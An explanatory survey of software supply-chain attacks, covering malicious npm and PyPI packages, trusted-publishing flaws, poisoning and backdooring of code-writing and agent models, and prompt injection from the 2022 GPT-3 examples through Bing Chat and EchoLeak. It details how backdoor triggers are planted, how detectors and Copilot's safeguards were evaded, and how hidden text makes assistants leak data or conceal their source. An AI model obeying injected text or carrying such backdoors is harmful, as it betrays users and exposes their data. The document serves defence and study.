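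Montaruli and colleagues set their detector's threshold to suit its users. For PyPI, they aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.1% and scanned 91,949 packages over 37 days. The detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised 2.18 false alarms, so just over half its alarms were real. A company that used only 1,596 packages could accept a false-positive rate of 10%, because it had to check just 1.24 false alarms a day. *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 packages newly uploaded to PyPI, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. Most of the false alarms were harmless test packages that used suspicious functions. Field trials can't measure how much malware a scanner misses, because reviewers concentrate on the packages it flags.

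Attackers can also evade package scanners, as they evade other classifiers. Montaruli and colleagues used a program to disguise malicious code without changing what it did, for example by encoding web addresses and rewriting calls to suspicious functions. The disguised packages got past several existing detectors 87% of the time. Adversarial training made their own detector 2.5 times as robust to these disguises, but it missed two undisguised malicious packages that the ordinary version had found. Most attackers have not needed such methods, and 80% of the packages in Guo and colleagues' collection used no evasion technique.

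Running a package can expose behaviour that appears only during or after installation, which is the main argument for dynamic analysis in *eDySec* (2026). But a scanner records only what the package does in the test environment. The DevGating malware, for example, stayed encrypted unless the popular `requests` package had already loaded.

### Protecting the right to publish

Two-factor login requires something besides a password, so it stops attackers who have only a reused or stolen password, as in the eslint-scope attack. It does not stop all phishing. The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) describes how an attacker tricked the maintainer of chalk, a popular JavaScript package, into handing over both a password and a one-time code. A passkey would have resisted this because it works only on the genuine site.

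Automated systems can't type in a two-factor code, so they have traditionally used tokens that bypass it. The npm worms stole these tokens, and GitHub has gradually restricted them. In October 2025 it set a default lifetime of seven days for new npm tokens that can publish, with a maximum of 90, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). In December npm cancelled its older "classic" tokens, which could last indefinitely, but maintainers could still create 90-day tokens that skipped the second factor. During the Mini Shai-Hulud attacks of May 2026, npm cancelled all bypass tokens that could publish, according to VPN Central's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*.

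Maintainers can still create npm granular access tokens that bypass two-factor authentication (2FA), but these tokens can no longer create other tokens or add maintainers. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) gives January 2027 as the target for ending direct publishing with them. npm also makes an account that controls important packages read-only for 72 hours if someone changes its email address or uses a recovery code, according to InfoQ (2026). This gives the real owner time to react.

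Trusted publishing removes the stored publishing token, so an attacker who copies a project's stored secrets won't find one. PyPI introduced it in 2023 and npm in July 2025. On npm, the maintainer specifies which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a credential that expires within minutes.

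However, anyone who can change the repository may now be able to publish. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers. On June 1, 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to poison at least 32 packages, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The changes bypassed code review because they never touched the protected main branch. Proulx (2026) explains that npm checked the workflow's filename but not its branch.

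Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes an optional setting that lets maintainers prevent this by limiting publishing to approved branches. The setting would not have helped against GHAPPIER, whose operator could change the main branch itself.

In May 2026, npm introduced staged publishing. The workflow uploads a release to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor login, according to @IT's *「悪意あるnpmパッケージをインストールさせない」 GitHubが発表した2つの防止策* (2026). Since September, maintainers have also had to wait for npm's malware scan to finish, as GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced. An attacker who controls only the repository can't get a release published unless the maintainer approves it without looking at it.

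### The trusted-publishing flaw

In October 2026 Bloom Security disclosed a way to exploit trusted publishing without stealing anything. npm had recorded each approved repository by name. If the maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name often became available for anyone to register. The new owner could add a workflow file with the expected filename, and npm would let that workflow publish the package.

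GitHub also gives every repository and owner a permanent number, and its identity tokens contained those numbers, but npm did not check them. Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 other vulnerable packages, with more than 10 million downloads in total. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reported that nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw.

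Bloom had told GitHub about the weakness on June 6, and GitHub announced a fix on October 2. The first successful release now ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity, and an unused configuration expires after 48 hours. GitHub did not say whether it had tied older configurations to permanent identities, so maintainers should check that every repository on their list is still theirs. Bloom says npm's equivalent system for GitLab, another code-hosting service, has the same weakness.

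### What provenance proves

Trusted publishing is often combined with provenance attestations, which record how a package was built. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework sets out what the record should contain. The Sigstore service signs the record with a short-lived certificate tied to the workflow's identity and adds it to a public log. Users can then check which repository, workflow and branch produced a package, and that nobody has altered the file since. Users who expect an attestation can spot a release that an attacker built on their own computer and uploaded with a stolen token.

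A malicious release published through the trusted-publishing flaw would also have had a valid attestation. The attestation would have named the attacker's repository, but under a name the project had once used. To recognize the release as malicious, a user would have had to know that the project had moved.

A package built from the right repository can still be malicious. On August 28, 2026, Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* described a poisoned release of a tool that generates code for web applications. The malware could start in three ways during installation. It stole cloud credentials and republished itself on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. According to The CyberSec Guru, the release had valid provenance because the attacker had used the project's own publishing workflow. The attestation correctly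 recorded that this workflow had built the file, but it didn't cover what the code did or whether the maintainers had wanted to release it.

The same thing had happened with keyv three weeks earlier, and happened again with GHAPPIER in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* cites the security firm CloudSEK's explanation that provenance attests where an artefact was built but does not show whether its source can be trusted.

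Missing provenance can still be a useful warning. An optional pnpm rule refuses a release that has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, the rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious versions, all of them from packages that had previously published such evidence. But the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding evidence of their own, because it checks only what kind of evidence exists. The rule also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of those failures came from one release, a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an older version of semver.

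### Responding to a poisoned package

Removing a poisoned package from the registry stops new installations, but any credentials the malware stole still work, and the malware may have left other files behind.

Suppose a company learns on Tuesday afternoon that version 4.2.1 of a package was malicious and was available from 9:10 to 12:20 that morning. It first has to find out which machines installed that version, and when. Lock files show which projects used it, but the team should also search the files' history because a later update may have replaced that version. Build logs, installers' caches and the records of any internal package server can show the installation times.

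Lock files miss tools that people installed outside a project, and they may also miss packages installed by AI agents. Bloom estimated that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's. Finding no malware on a machine is weak evidence that the machine is clean, because programs such as GHAPPIER delete themselves from the disk as they run. CloudSEK therefore advised treating a lock file that names the poisoned version as a sign of infection, even if no malware is found.

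The team then disconnects the affected machines from the network and pauses automated builds and releases, so the malware can't send out more data or publish anything else. The team should leave the machines switched on until someone has copied their memory. In the keyv attack, according to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, the program that stole passwords ran in memory and left little on the disk. The team should also save the package file, the lock file and all relevant logs. Hosted build machines often disappear when a job ends, so the team should save their logs early.

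Next, someone has to revoke and replace every credential the malware could have reached, working from a clean machine because passwords changed on an infected one may go straight to the attacker. The malware in the keyv attack looked for npm and GitHub tokens, cloud credentials, keys for payment and messaging services, password-manager files and VPN settings. If the team can't tell which of these the malware took, it has to assume the malware took them all.

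An attacker can resume the attack with any credential the team forgets to revoke. After the first two poisoned releases of Ultralytics in December 2024, the attacker published two more with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked. Attackers can also use a stolen credential to create new ones. Until GitHub restricted bypass tokens, for example, a thief could use one to create more tokens or add a maintainer to a package, and these would keep their access after the original token was revoked. The team therefore has to look for accounts, tokens and permissions that appeared after 9:10 on Tuesday, and remove any that it did not create.

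It also has to check what the attacker published. Maintainers can compare their own records with each account's releases since that time on every registry the account can reach. They should also look for changes to workflows and trusted-publishing settings, and for unfamiliar public repositories, where worms often post stolen data. If the attacker has poisoned one of the company's own packages, anyone who installed it has to begin the same process.

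The team can then wipe the affected machines and rebuild them with package versions from before the attack. Uninstalling the poisoned package isn't enough, since malware such as DevGating leaves behind a file that runs whenever Python starts. The team should also empty the build caches, since Ultralytics' first poisoned releases came from one. It should rebuild any product it built on an affected machine after 9:10, even if the source code has not changed.

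The company should report the package to the registry and its maintainers as soon as it confirms the problem, without waiting for the rebuild. Customers need the exact versions and times so they can search their records. Public advisories matter because many security tools check a project's dependencies against lists of known malicious versions. When CloudSEK published its report on GHAPPIER, 11 days after the attack, neither GitHub's advisory database nor OSV, another public database, had an entry for it. A registry can also use the details to block copies. After the first Shai-Hulud attack, GitHub removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*.

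## Poisoned repositories as training data for code-writing models, 2020 to 2026

Harmful code in a public repository can also do damage without running, if a code-writing model learns from it. Model developers often choose training repositories by popularity. Schuster, Song and colleagues noted in *You Autocomplete Me* (2020) that about 600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, could put a Python project among the 5,000 most popular. Some websites sell stars, so an attacker could buy enough to get a repository into the training data.

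### How a model learns to suggest insecure code

A programmer using a code model to write a function that encrypts messages needs to choose an encryption mode. If most training files with similar code use a secure mode, the model will probably suggest one. An attacker can publish hundreds of files that use an insecure mode in similar code, and a model trained on them becomes more likely to suggest it. The files have to look like real code but don't have to work.

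This attack affects everyone who uses the model for that task. To affect only some of them, the attacker can plant a backdoor. Some of the files contain a trigger, such as a particular comment or a company's copyright notice, followed by the insecure mode, while others omit the trigger and use a secure mode. The model learns to suggest the insecure mode mainly when the trigger is present, so someone who tests it on code without the trigger may notice nothing wrong.

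### The early attacks

Schuster and colleagues tested poisoning on two autocompletion models, one based on OpenAI's GPT-2 and the other on Pythia, a design that Microsoft used in its Visual Studio editor. They trained both on 2,800 popular repositories, plus at least 800 planted files for each mistake they wanted to teach. One mistake was to encrypt with ECB, an old mode that reveals patterns in a message because it encrypts identical blocks identically. The attack made ECB the GPT-2 model's first suggestion every time. The Pythia model still never suggested ECB first, but it learned another mistake, suggesting an outdated protocol for secure connections first in 39.5% of tests. Neither model became noticeably less accurate overall, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the attack.

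Attacks aimed at particular projects were less precise. The GPT-2 model ranked ECB first in 49.5% of tests on the targeted projects, but also in 22% of tests on other projects.

These planted files contained the insecure code openly. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) used a single rule in Semgrep, a static analysis tool, to find all such files for one flaw. They then moved the insecure code into comments and documentation, which static analysis tools usually ignore but models still learn from, and called this attack Covert.

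Their other attack, TrojanPuzzle, also leaves out a telltale word. The attacker makes several copies of each planted example. In each copy, a different random word appears both in an earlier line and in the insecure code, so the model learns to copy the word from that line into the code. If the victim's file has the missing word in a similar line, the model can suggest the complete insecure code. For one flaw in web applications, more than 98% of the relevant files already had the word in an import statement.

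A scanner could still recognise the insecure code once the model had written it. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore used GPT-4 to rewrite the code until scanners no longer flagged it, while keeping the flaw. Their attack, CodeBreaker, evaded five static analysis tools, and a more heavily disguised version also evaded GPT-4 when they used it as a detector.

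| Attack | Model | Poisoned files | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, aimed at all projects | GPT-2 autocompleter | At least 800 for each mistake | ECB was the first suggestion in 0% of tests before the attack and 100% after it |
| Covert | 350 million parameters | 0.2% of the fine-tuning files | 41.25% of test prompts produced at least one insecure suggestion in ten |
| TrojanPuzzle | 350 million parameters | 0.2% of the fine-tuning files | 20.42% of test prompts produced at least one insecure suggestion in ten |
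| CodeBreaker, the version that evades GPT-4 | 350 million parameters | 160 of 80,000 fine-tuning files (0.2%) | 23 of 40 test prompts (57.5%) produced at least one insecure suggestion in ten |

The CodeBreaker result covers one flaw, while the Covert and TrojanPuzzle results are averages over four, so the table does not show that CodeBreaker is the most effective of the three. On that flaw, an undisguised attack succeeded on 22 of the 40 prompts, which suggests that the disguise reduced the attack's success rate only slightly.

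With a comment as the trigger, CodeBreaker produced 185 insecure suggestions out of 400 when the trigger was present and one when it was absent. With an ordinary import line as the trigger, it produced 175 and 31. A tester would have had a better chance of noticing the second backdoor because it produced more insecure suggestions without the trigger.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

The percentages in the table refer to fine-tuning, in which someone trains an existing model further on a smaller collection. Pretraining, which first teaches a model language, uses far more text. If an attack on pretraining needed a fixed percentage of the data, larger models would be safer because the attacker would have to plant more.

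Take a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Earlier research had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data, which here is 260 million tokens. If each planted document has 1,680 tokens, the attacker needs

260,000,000 / 1,680 ≈ 155,000 documents.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) that far fewer poisoned documents could be enough to plant a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and planted a backdoor in every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

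The largest model also trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The extra text would dilute the poison, but larger models can learn from fewer examples, and the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out. If this holds for still larger models, attacks become easier as training sets grow, because the attacker needs the same number of documents and has more places to plant them.

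Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, so the model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. Unlike gibberish, insecure code has to fit the surrounding program and look normal, so teaching a model to write it could take quite a different number of poisoned documents. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

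Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a more dangerous backdoor did survive. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, including some poisoned documents, and then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The most effective documents looked like ordinary technical notes and stated that a certain command belonged with the trigger, which was any file path containing the word "anthropic". The command would download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

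With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. The smallest (600 million) did so for 13.1%. None of the later training stages removed the backdoor, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

But poisoning 0.1% of the data took about 500,000 documents. In a separate test on the 4-billion-parameter model, with a less effective trigger made of rare characters, Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, and the success rate fell from 20% to 1.4%. That was still ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, so 250 documents are not enough for every kind of backdoor.

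### Clean data that strengthens a poison

In the gibberish experiment, adding more clean data made little difference. Adding it can even help the attacker, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up habits from the output of another copy of itself even when those habits don't appear in the output.

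A fresh copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

The effect also appeared without any copying between models, in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training on these, the classifier misread other digits with the patch as 7 only 9.8% of the time. When the training data also included 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, the rate was 60.5%.

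Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears together with the same kind of task, so training cannot separate their effects and mostly links the unwanted behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the task without the trigger show that the task is not responsible. They express this in a simplified formula for L, the share of the behaviour that the model shows on other tasks when the trigger is present:

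L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀)).

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With nₚ = 5,000, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and no clean examples,

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03.

With 100,000 closely matching clean examples,

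L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76.

Unrelated clean data has q = 0 and leaves L at 0.03. The values of a and c are illustrative, so the formula's closeness to the measured 72% is not evidence that the formula is correct.

These experiments used the digit classifier and two small fine-tuned language models, and none tried to make a model suggest insecure code. But a large collection of public code might well supply the necessary contrast, since many of its files do similar things without the trigger. A developer could test a suspicious batch of files alone, find no effect, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with good code.

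### Models that are already poisoned

A company can also download a model that someone has already poisoned. Anyone can publish models on sites such as Hugging Face, and some model files can run code when loaded. Python's pickle format, long a common way to store models, contains instructions for rebuilding objects, and these can call almost any function on the machine. Loading a stranger's pickle file is therefore as risky as running a stranger's program, and a team that has loaded a malicious one should respond as it would to a poisoned package. The safetensors format avoids this danger because it stores only the model's numbers and a description of them.

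A safe file format does not protect against a backdoor in the model's weights. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) trained open code models to write insecure code when the programmer's existing code followed a particular formatting style. Many projects apply such a style automatically, and 68% of the leading Python projects the researchers examined enforced one. An attacker would therefore not have to insert a trigger into anyone's code.

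One model with 32 billion parameters failed to check input properly in 95% of its completions when the trigger style was present. Its scores on standard programming tests fell by less than 6%. The backdoor also survived further training meant to remove it, and static analysis did not reliably catch the code it produced. However, Tran and colleagues had full control over the model's fine-tuning. An attacker who can only publish files and hope that a developer collects them has much less control.

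### Evidence from outside experiments

There seems to be no public record of poisoned repositories causing a code model to suggest a security flaw to real users. This is weak reassurance, because such a flaw would look like the ones that people and models often introduce by mistake.

In the closest documented case, in November 2024, a man asked ChatGPT for a program to buy cryptocurrency, and the program sent his wallet's private key to a scam site. He lost about $2,500 within half an hour of running it, according to *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025). The scammers had spread documentation for the site across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other platforms, where programmers and language model developers could find it.

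Chen and colleagues then gave four widely used models programming requests based on the contents of known scam pages. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address, although the models had not searched the web. The researchers selected 1,377 requests for which all four models had produced such an address and tried them on seven models released in 2025, which produced malicious addresses for 12.9% to 47.3% of them.

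About a quarter of the requests themselves mentioned a scam site, but excluding them gives a similar range, 13.8% to 48.8%. Because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble, the rates are much higher than a programmer should expect in everyday work. The results are good evidence that models absorb harmful material from the web, but they don't establish that anyone planted it to influence a model.

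### Finding the poison

Developers can look for poison in the training data, in the finished model or in the code it writes. If a small number of documents is enough to poison a model, filtering the data has to be very thorough. For example, if an attacker plants 25,000 documents and needs 250 of them to get through, a filter that catches 99% still lets enough through.

Static analysis tools can remove openly insecure files like those in the 2020 attack, but they miss code hidden in comments and CodeBreaker's disguised code. Unusual size is also a poor test. The files in the 2020 attack averaged 180,000 lines in total. Only 1.5% of repositories were that big, but they supplied about 42% of the code in the training collection. An attacker could also spread the files over several repositories.

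To detect poisoned files, Schuster and colleagues tried two methods that look for unusual patterns in a model's internal response to each file. They gave the defender some of the attacker's files as examples, which made detection easier. In the ECB attack on GPT-2 that targeted all projects, one method caught 86% of the poisoned files but also flagged 81% of the harmless ones. The best result, against a different attack, was 100% of the poisoned files caught and 17.8% of the harmless ones flagged. Removing the flagged files would still discard a large part of the training data.

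Searching a finished model for poisoning does not require access to its training data. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a tool that does this without knowing the trigger. A poisoned model tends to complete the planted code once it has the first word or symbol, so CodeScan adds each possible first token to 20 unfinished programs and compares the structure of the completions. If many share a structure, another language model checks it for a security flaw.

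CodeScan classified more than 97% of 117 models correctly. Its language model could also recognise some disguised code that GPT-4 had missed, so CodeBreaker's advantage over detectors may not last. However, the defender has to name the kinds of flaw to look for, and the test covered only three. The test also did not include triggers based on formatting style, and 1% to 5% of the poisoned models' training data was poisoned, compared with 0.2% in the earlier attacks.

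Checking the code a model writes can catch flaws wherever they came from. Static analysis recognises the plain insecure code that the Covert and TrojanPuzzle attacks produce, even though it misses their poisoned training files. For malicious web addresses, Chen and colleagues recommend looking up every address in databases of known scams before showing the code to the user. General safety filters missed most malicious outputs. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.43%. Telling a model to search the web and check its own addresses reduced its rate of malicious addresses from about 50% to 29%. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, because the attacker's command has to appear at that point whatever the trigger was.

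### Responding to a poisoned model

A team that suspects poisoning should stop using the model but keep a copy, along with the prompts that produced the bad code. An unpoisoned model can make the same mistake, so the team should run those prompts on both the suspect model and an earlier version or a similar model, then compare the results. It should also change one feature of the prompts at a time to look for a trigger.

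If developers record the repository, account and version behind each training file, they can search for suspicious code, find the accounts that published it and examine everything else from those accounts. Without that record, they may have to search the entire collection for a pattern they only partly know.

Further training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors. It slowly weakened a backdoor tested by Souly and colleagues that made a model switch from English to German, but it left the command backdoor almost unchanged. Schuster and colleagues tried fine-pruning, which removes the least active parts of a network and then retrains it on trusted data. Afterwards, the GPT-2 model no longer suggested ECB first, but ECB was still among its first five suggestions in 93.6% of tests. Fine-pruning also reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points for the GPT-2 model and 7 for the Pythia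 model.

The safer course is to return to a version from before the poisoned files entered the training data, remove the files and train again. The team should then test the new model as a whole, with and without any suspected trigger, because tests on separate batches of data could miss the effect that Clarke and colleagues found.

Some assistants also look up code examples while they work, so an attacker can influence them without altering their training data. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) describes how to add a flaw to a harmless example while keeping the names and comments that make it match programmers' requests. In this case, the team can delete the example without changing the model.

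Replacing the model does not repair programs that already contain its suggestions. The team has to find the code that people accepted while the poisoned model was in use and search it for the flaw, including versions of the flaw that are written differently. If the model put a malicious address or command into a program that someone ran, the team should also replace any passwords and keys that the program could reach.

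## How prompt injection was found and how it reaches real systems, 2022 to 2026

Prompt injection works on a finished model as soon as it reads the attacker's text, whereas poisoning a code model requires planting files before training and hoping that a developer collects them. The first public examples of prompt injection needed only a sentence. On September 11, 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate some English text into French. The text included an instruction to ignore the directions above and translate the sentence as "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 answered with that phrase. It gave the same answer after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions designed to trick it.

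The programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He pointed out that people were already building software that worked like Goodside's test, joining a customer's text to a fixed instruction and sending both to GPT-3. He also got the model to print the fixed instruction, which a company might regard as a trade secret.

The security company Preamble had found the weakness before Goodside and reported it privately to OpenAI on May 3. It published its account on September 22 as *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble had called the weakness "command injection".

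By then the public had tried the attack on a real product. On September 15 a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon got the bot to reveal its instructions, and one got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

The first measurements came in November. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples and added short handwritten attacks. The best attack on the most capable model made it print a hostile sentence chosen by the attacker in 58.6% of attempts. Getting the model to reveal the application's own instructions was harder and depended heavily on wording. Asking it to print them worked 2.9% of the time, while asking it to spell-check them worked 23.6% of the time, the best rate achieved.

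The most capable model was also the easiest to attack. The previous version printed the sentence in only 30.5% of attempts, and the smallest model in 13.8%. This is probably because a model that follows instructions better also follows the attacker's instructions better. The pattern did not hold perfectly even among these five models, and it is weak evidence about later ones, which developers have trained to resist such attacks.

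### One sequence of tokens

The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any fetched text as one sequence of tokens, and every part of it can affect the answer. An email assistant may have a rule against sharing messages with outsiders, but an instruction inside a message can affect the answer in the same way as that rule.

Developers now usually put special markers in the prompt to show where the rules end and the user's request begins, but these markers are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text. Training can give the model a strong tendency to put less weight on orders that follow a certain marker, but the software doesn't enforce this. Willison noted that one version of GPT-3 already accepted the instruction and the input separately, yet injections in the input still worked.

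### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison compared the attack to SQL injection, as NIST's taxonomy later did. Suppose a website looks up customers by joining a fixed database command to whatever name a visitor types. A visitor can type a quotation mark followed by a command to delete the customer table. The database treats the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the rest.

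Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the database a command with a placeholder where the name belongs, then sending the name separately. The command's structure is already fixed, so nothing in the name can become part of it. Willison hoped that language models might offer something similar. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In April 2023 he added to his first post that separating instructions from data looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were then designed.

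Unlike a database, which can store a name without understanding it, a model has to interpret a message to summarise it, and the message can change the model's output in the process. Developers also cannot just forbid a model to act on what it reads, because users often want it to. For example, someone may ask an assistant to set up a printer by following the manual, which consists of instructions written by a stranger.

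Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's generative AI security project, no longer thinks developers can largely avoid prompt injection by taking enough care. He told ReversingLabs that three years earlier, it had seemed comparable to SQL injection in that respect.

### How it differs from jailbreaking

According to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a jailbreak makes a forbidden request look acceptable, for example by presenting it as part of a story, while a prompt injection makes an outsider's text look like an instruction from someone entitled to give one.

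An injected request may be ordinary. Assistants routinely send files, so "send this file to this address" breaks no rule about harmful content. It is an attack because the person asking has no right to the file. A model trained to refuse every request for harmful content could therefore still be open to injection.

An attacker can combine prompt injection with jailbreaking. For instance, a web page might contain a jailbreak that makes the model give its user an answer the developer's restrictions would normally prevent.

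### When someone else plants the text

Goodside typed his own attacks, and a person who attacks only their own session can usually do only limited harm. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. The attacker might put instructions on a web page that ranks highly in searches, send them by email, or hide them in text that people copy from a website and paste into a chatbot. The attacker can also use a short injection to make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

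Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser. They hid instructions in a part of the page that browsers do not display. One set instructed Bing Chat to find out the user's real name, as a government might want to do to a journalist. Bing Chat asked about the user's plans and work, and then whether the user wrote under a pen name. Once it had the name, it offered a link to a supposedly exclusive community. The link's address contained a code based on the name. The injected text instructed Bing Chat to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but did not suggest any of these tactics.

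Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed in a jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it arrived through a web page. While writing an answer, Bing Chat still deleted it if it clearly broke the rules, but it kept following the injected text when the user asked further questions.

The researchers also built a mock assistant on GPT-4 that could read and send email and save notes. One injected email made it forward the injection to everyone in the user's address book. Another injection made the assistant save part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked about the last conversation and it read the notes.

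The paper tested these attacks with prepared emails and pages and gives no success rates. It shows that each attack was possible, but not how often it would work against a product in ordinary use. Attacks on a code-writing assistant, for example, were much less effective inside larger programs.

### An invoice with a hidden request

Suppose a bookkeeper has an AI assistant that can read the company's emails and shared files. A stranger emails a PDF invoice. The stranger has added a request at the bottom, in tiny white letters, for any AI system reading the document to look up the company's largest customer and include the name in its answer in a particular way.

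Nothing happens until two weeks after the email arrives, when the bookkeeper asks the assistant for a summary of the month's invoices. The software finds the PDF, extracts its text and adds it to the model's context. Extraction normally discards font colour and size, so the hidden request now looks like any other line of the invoice. If the model follows the request, the assistant searches the shared files, which the bookkeeper is allowed to read, and finds the customer's name.

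An assistant that can send email could email the customer's name to the stranger. One that can only write answers could include an image whose web address points to the stranger's server and contains the name. To display the image, the bookkeeper's program requests that address, and the server records the request. The bookkeeper sees a normal summary, perhaps with a broken image.

Other routes include a search query or a link that the bookkeeper has to click. The attacker may not need to get any data out of the company. If the hidden text makes the summary show a different bank account, the bookkeeper may pay the stranger.

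### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot in much the same way. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails and files. Ravia (2025) describes the discovery in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attacker sent the victim one email, and the victim did not have to open it or click on anything. The email took effect when the victim asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email while answering.

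Microsoft had several safeguards in the way, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack got past each of them:

| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming text | The email read like an ordinary business request to its human recipient |
| A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers | The attack used a less common way of writing a link, which the filter did not recognise |
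| The browser loaded pictures only from approved websites | One of the approved Microsoft services would fetch a page from any address on request |

The first step was an evasion attack of the kind spammers had used against filters 20 years earlier. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer would not have shown the victim the source of the attack.

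Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, without customers having to do anything, and published an advisory on June 11. It rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and called it "AI command injection", almost the name Preamble had used in 2022.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known injection to cause real data theft from a product in use. But it was researchers who carried it out, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone else had. Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. In each case the assistant could read private data, took in text from outsiders and had some way to send data out. EchoLeak added proof that an attacker could defeat several safeguards in a row, in a product from one of the largest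 software companies.

### Hidden text in papers, résumés and court filings

People outside security research have used simpler versions. In 2025 some academics hid instructions in preprints of their papers, hoping to influence reviewers who left the assessment to a language model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, cite this as one of the few incidents reported outside laboratories and call the reports largely anecdotal.

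Their own study, the first large count, covered 196,682 résumés, dated 2019 to 2025, from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. A program flagged 2,030 of them, or about 1%, for containing text that a person would not see, such as letters smaller than 4 points or nearly the same colour as the background. GPT-5 then judged whether each hidden passage was an attempt to manipulate screening or a formatting accident.

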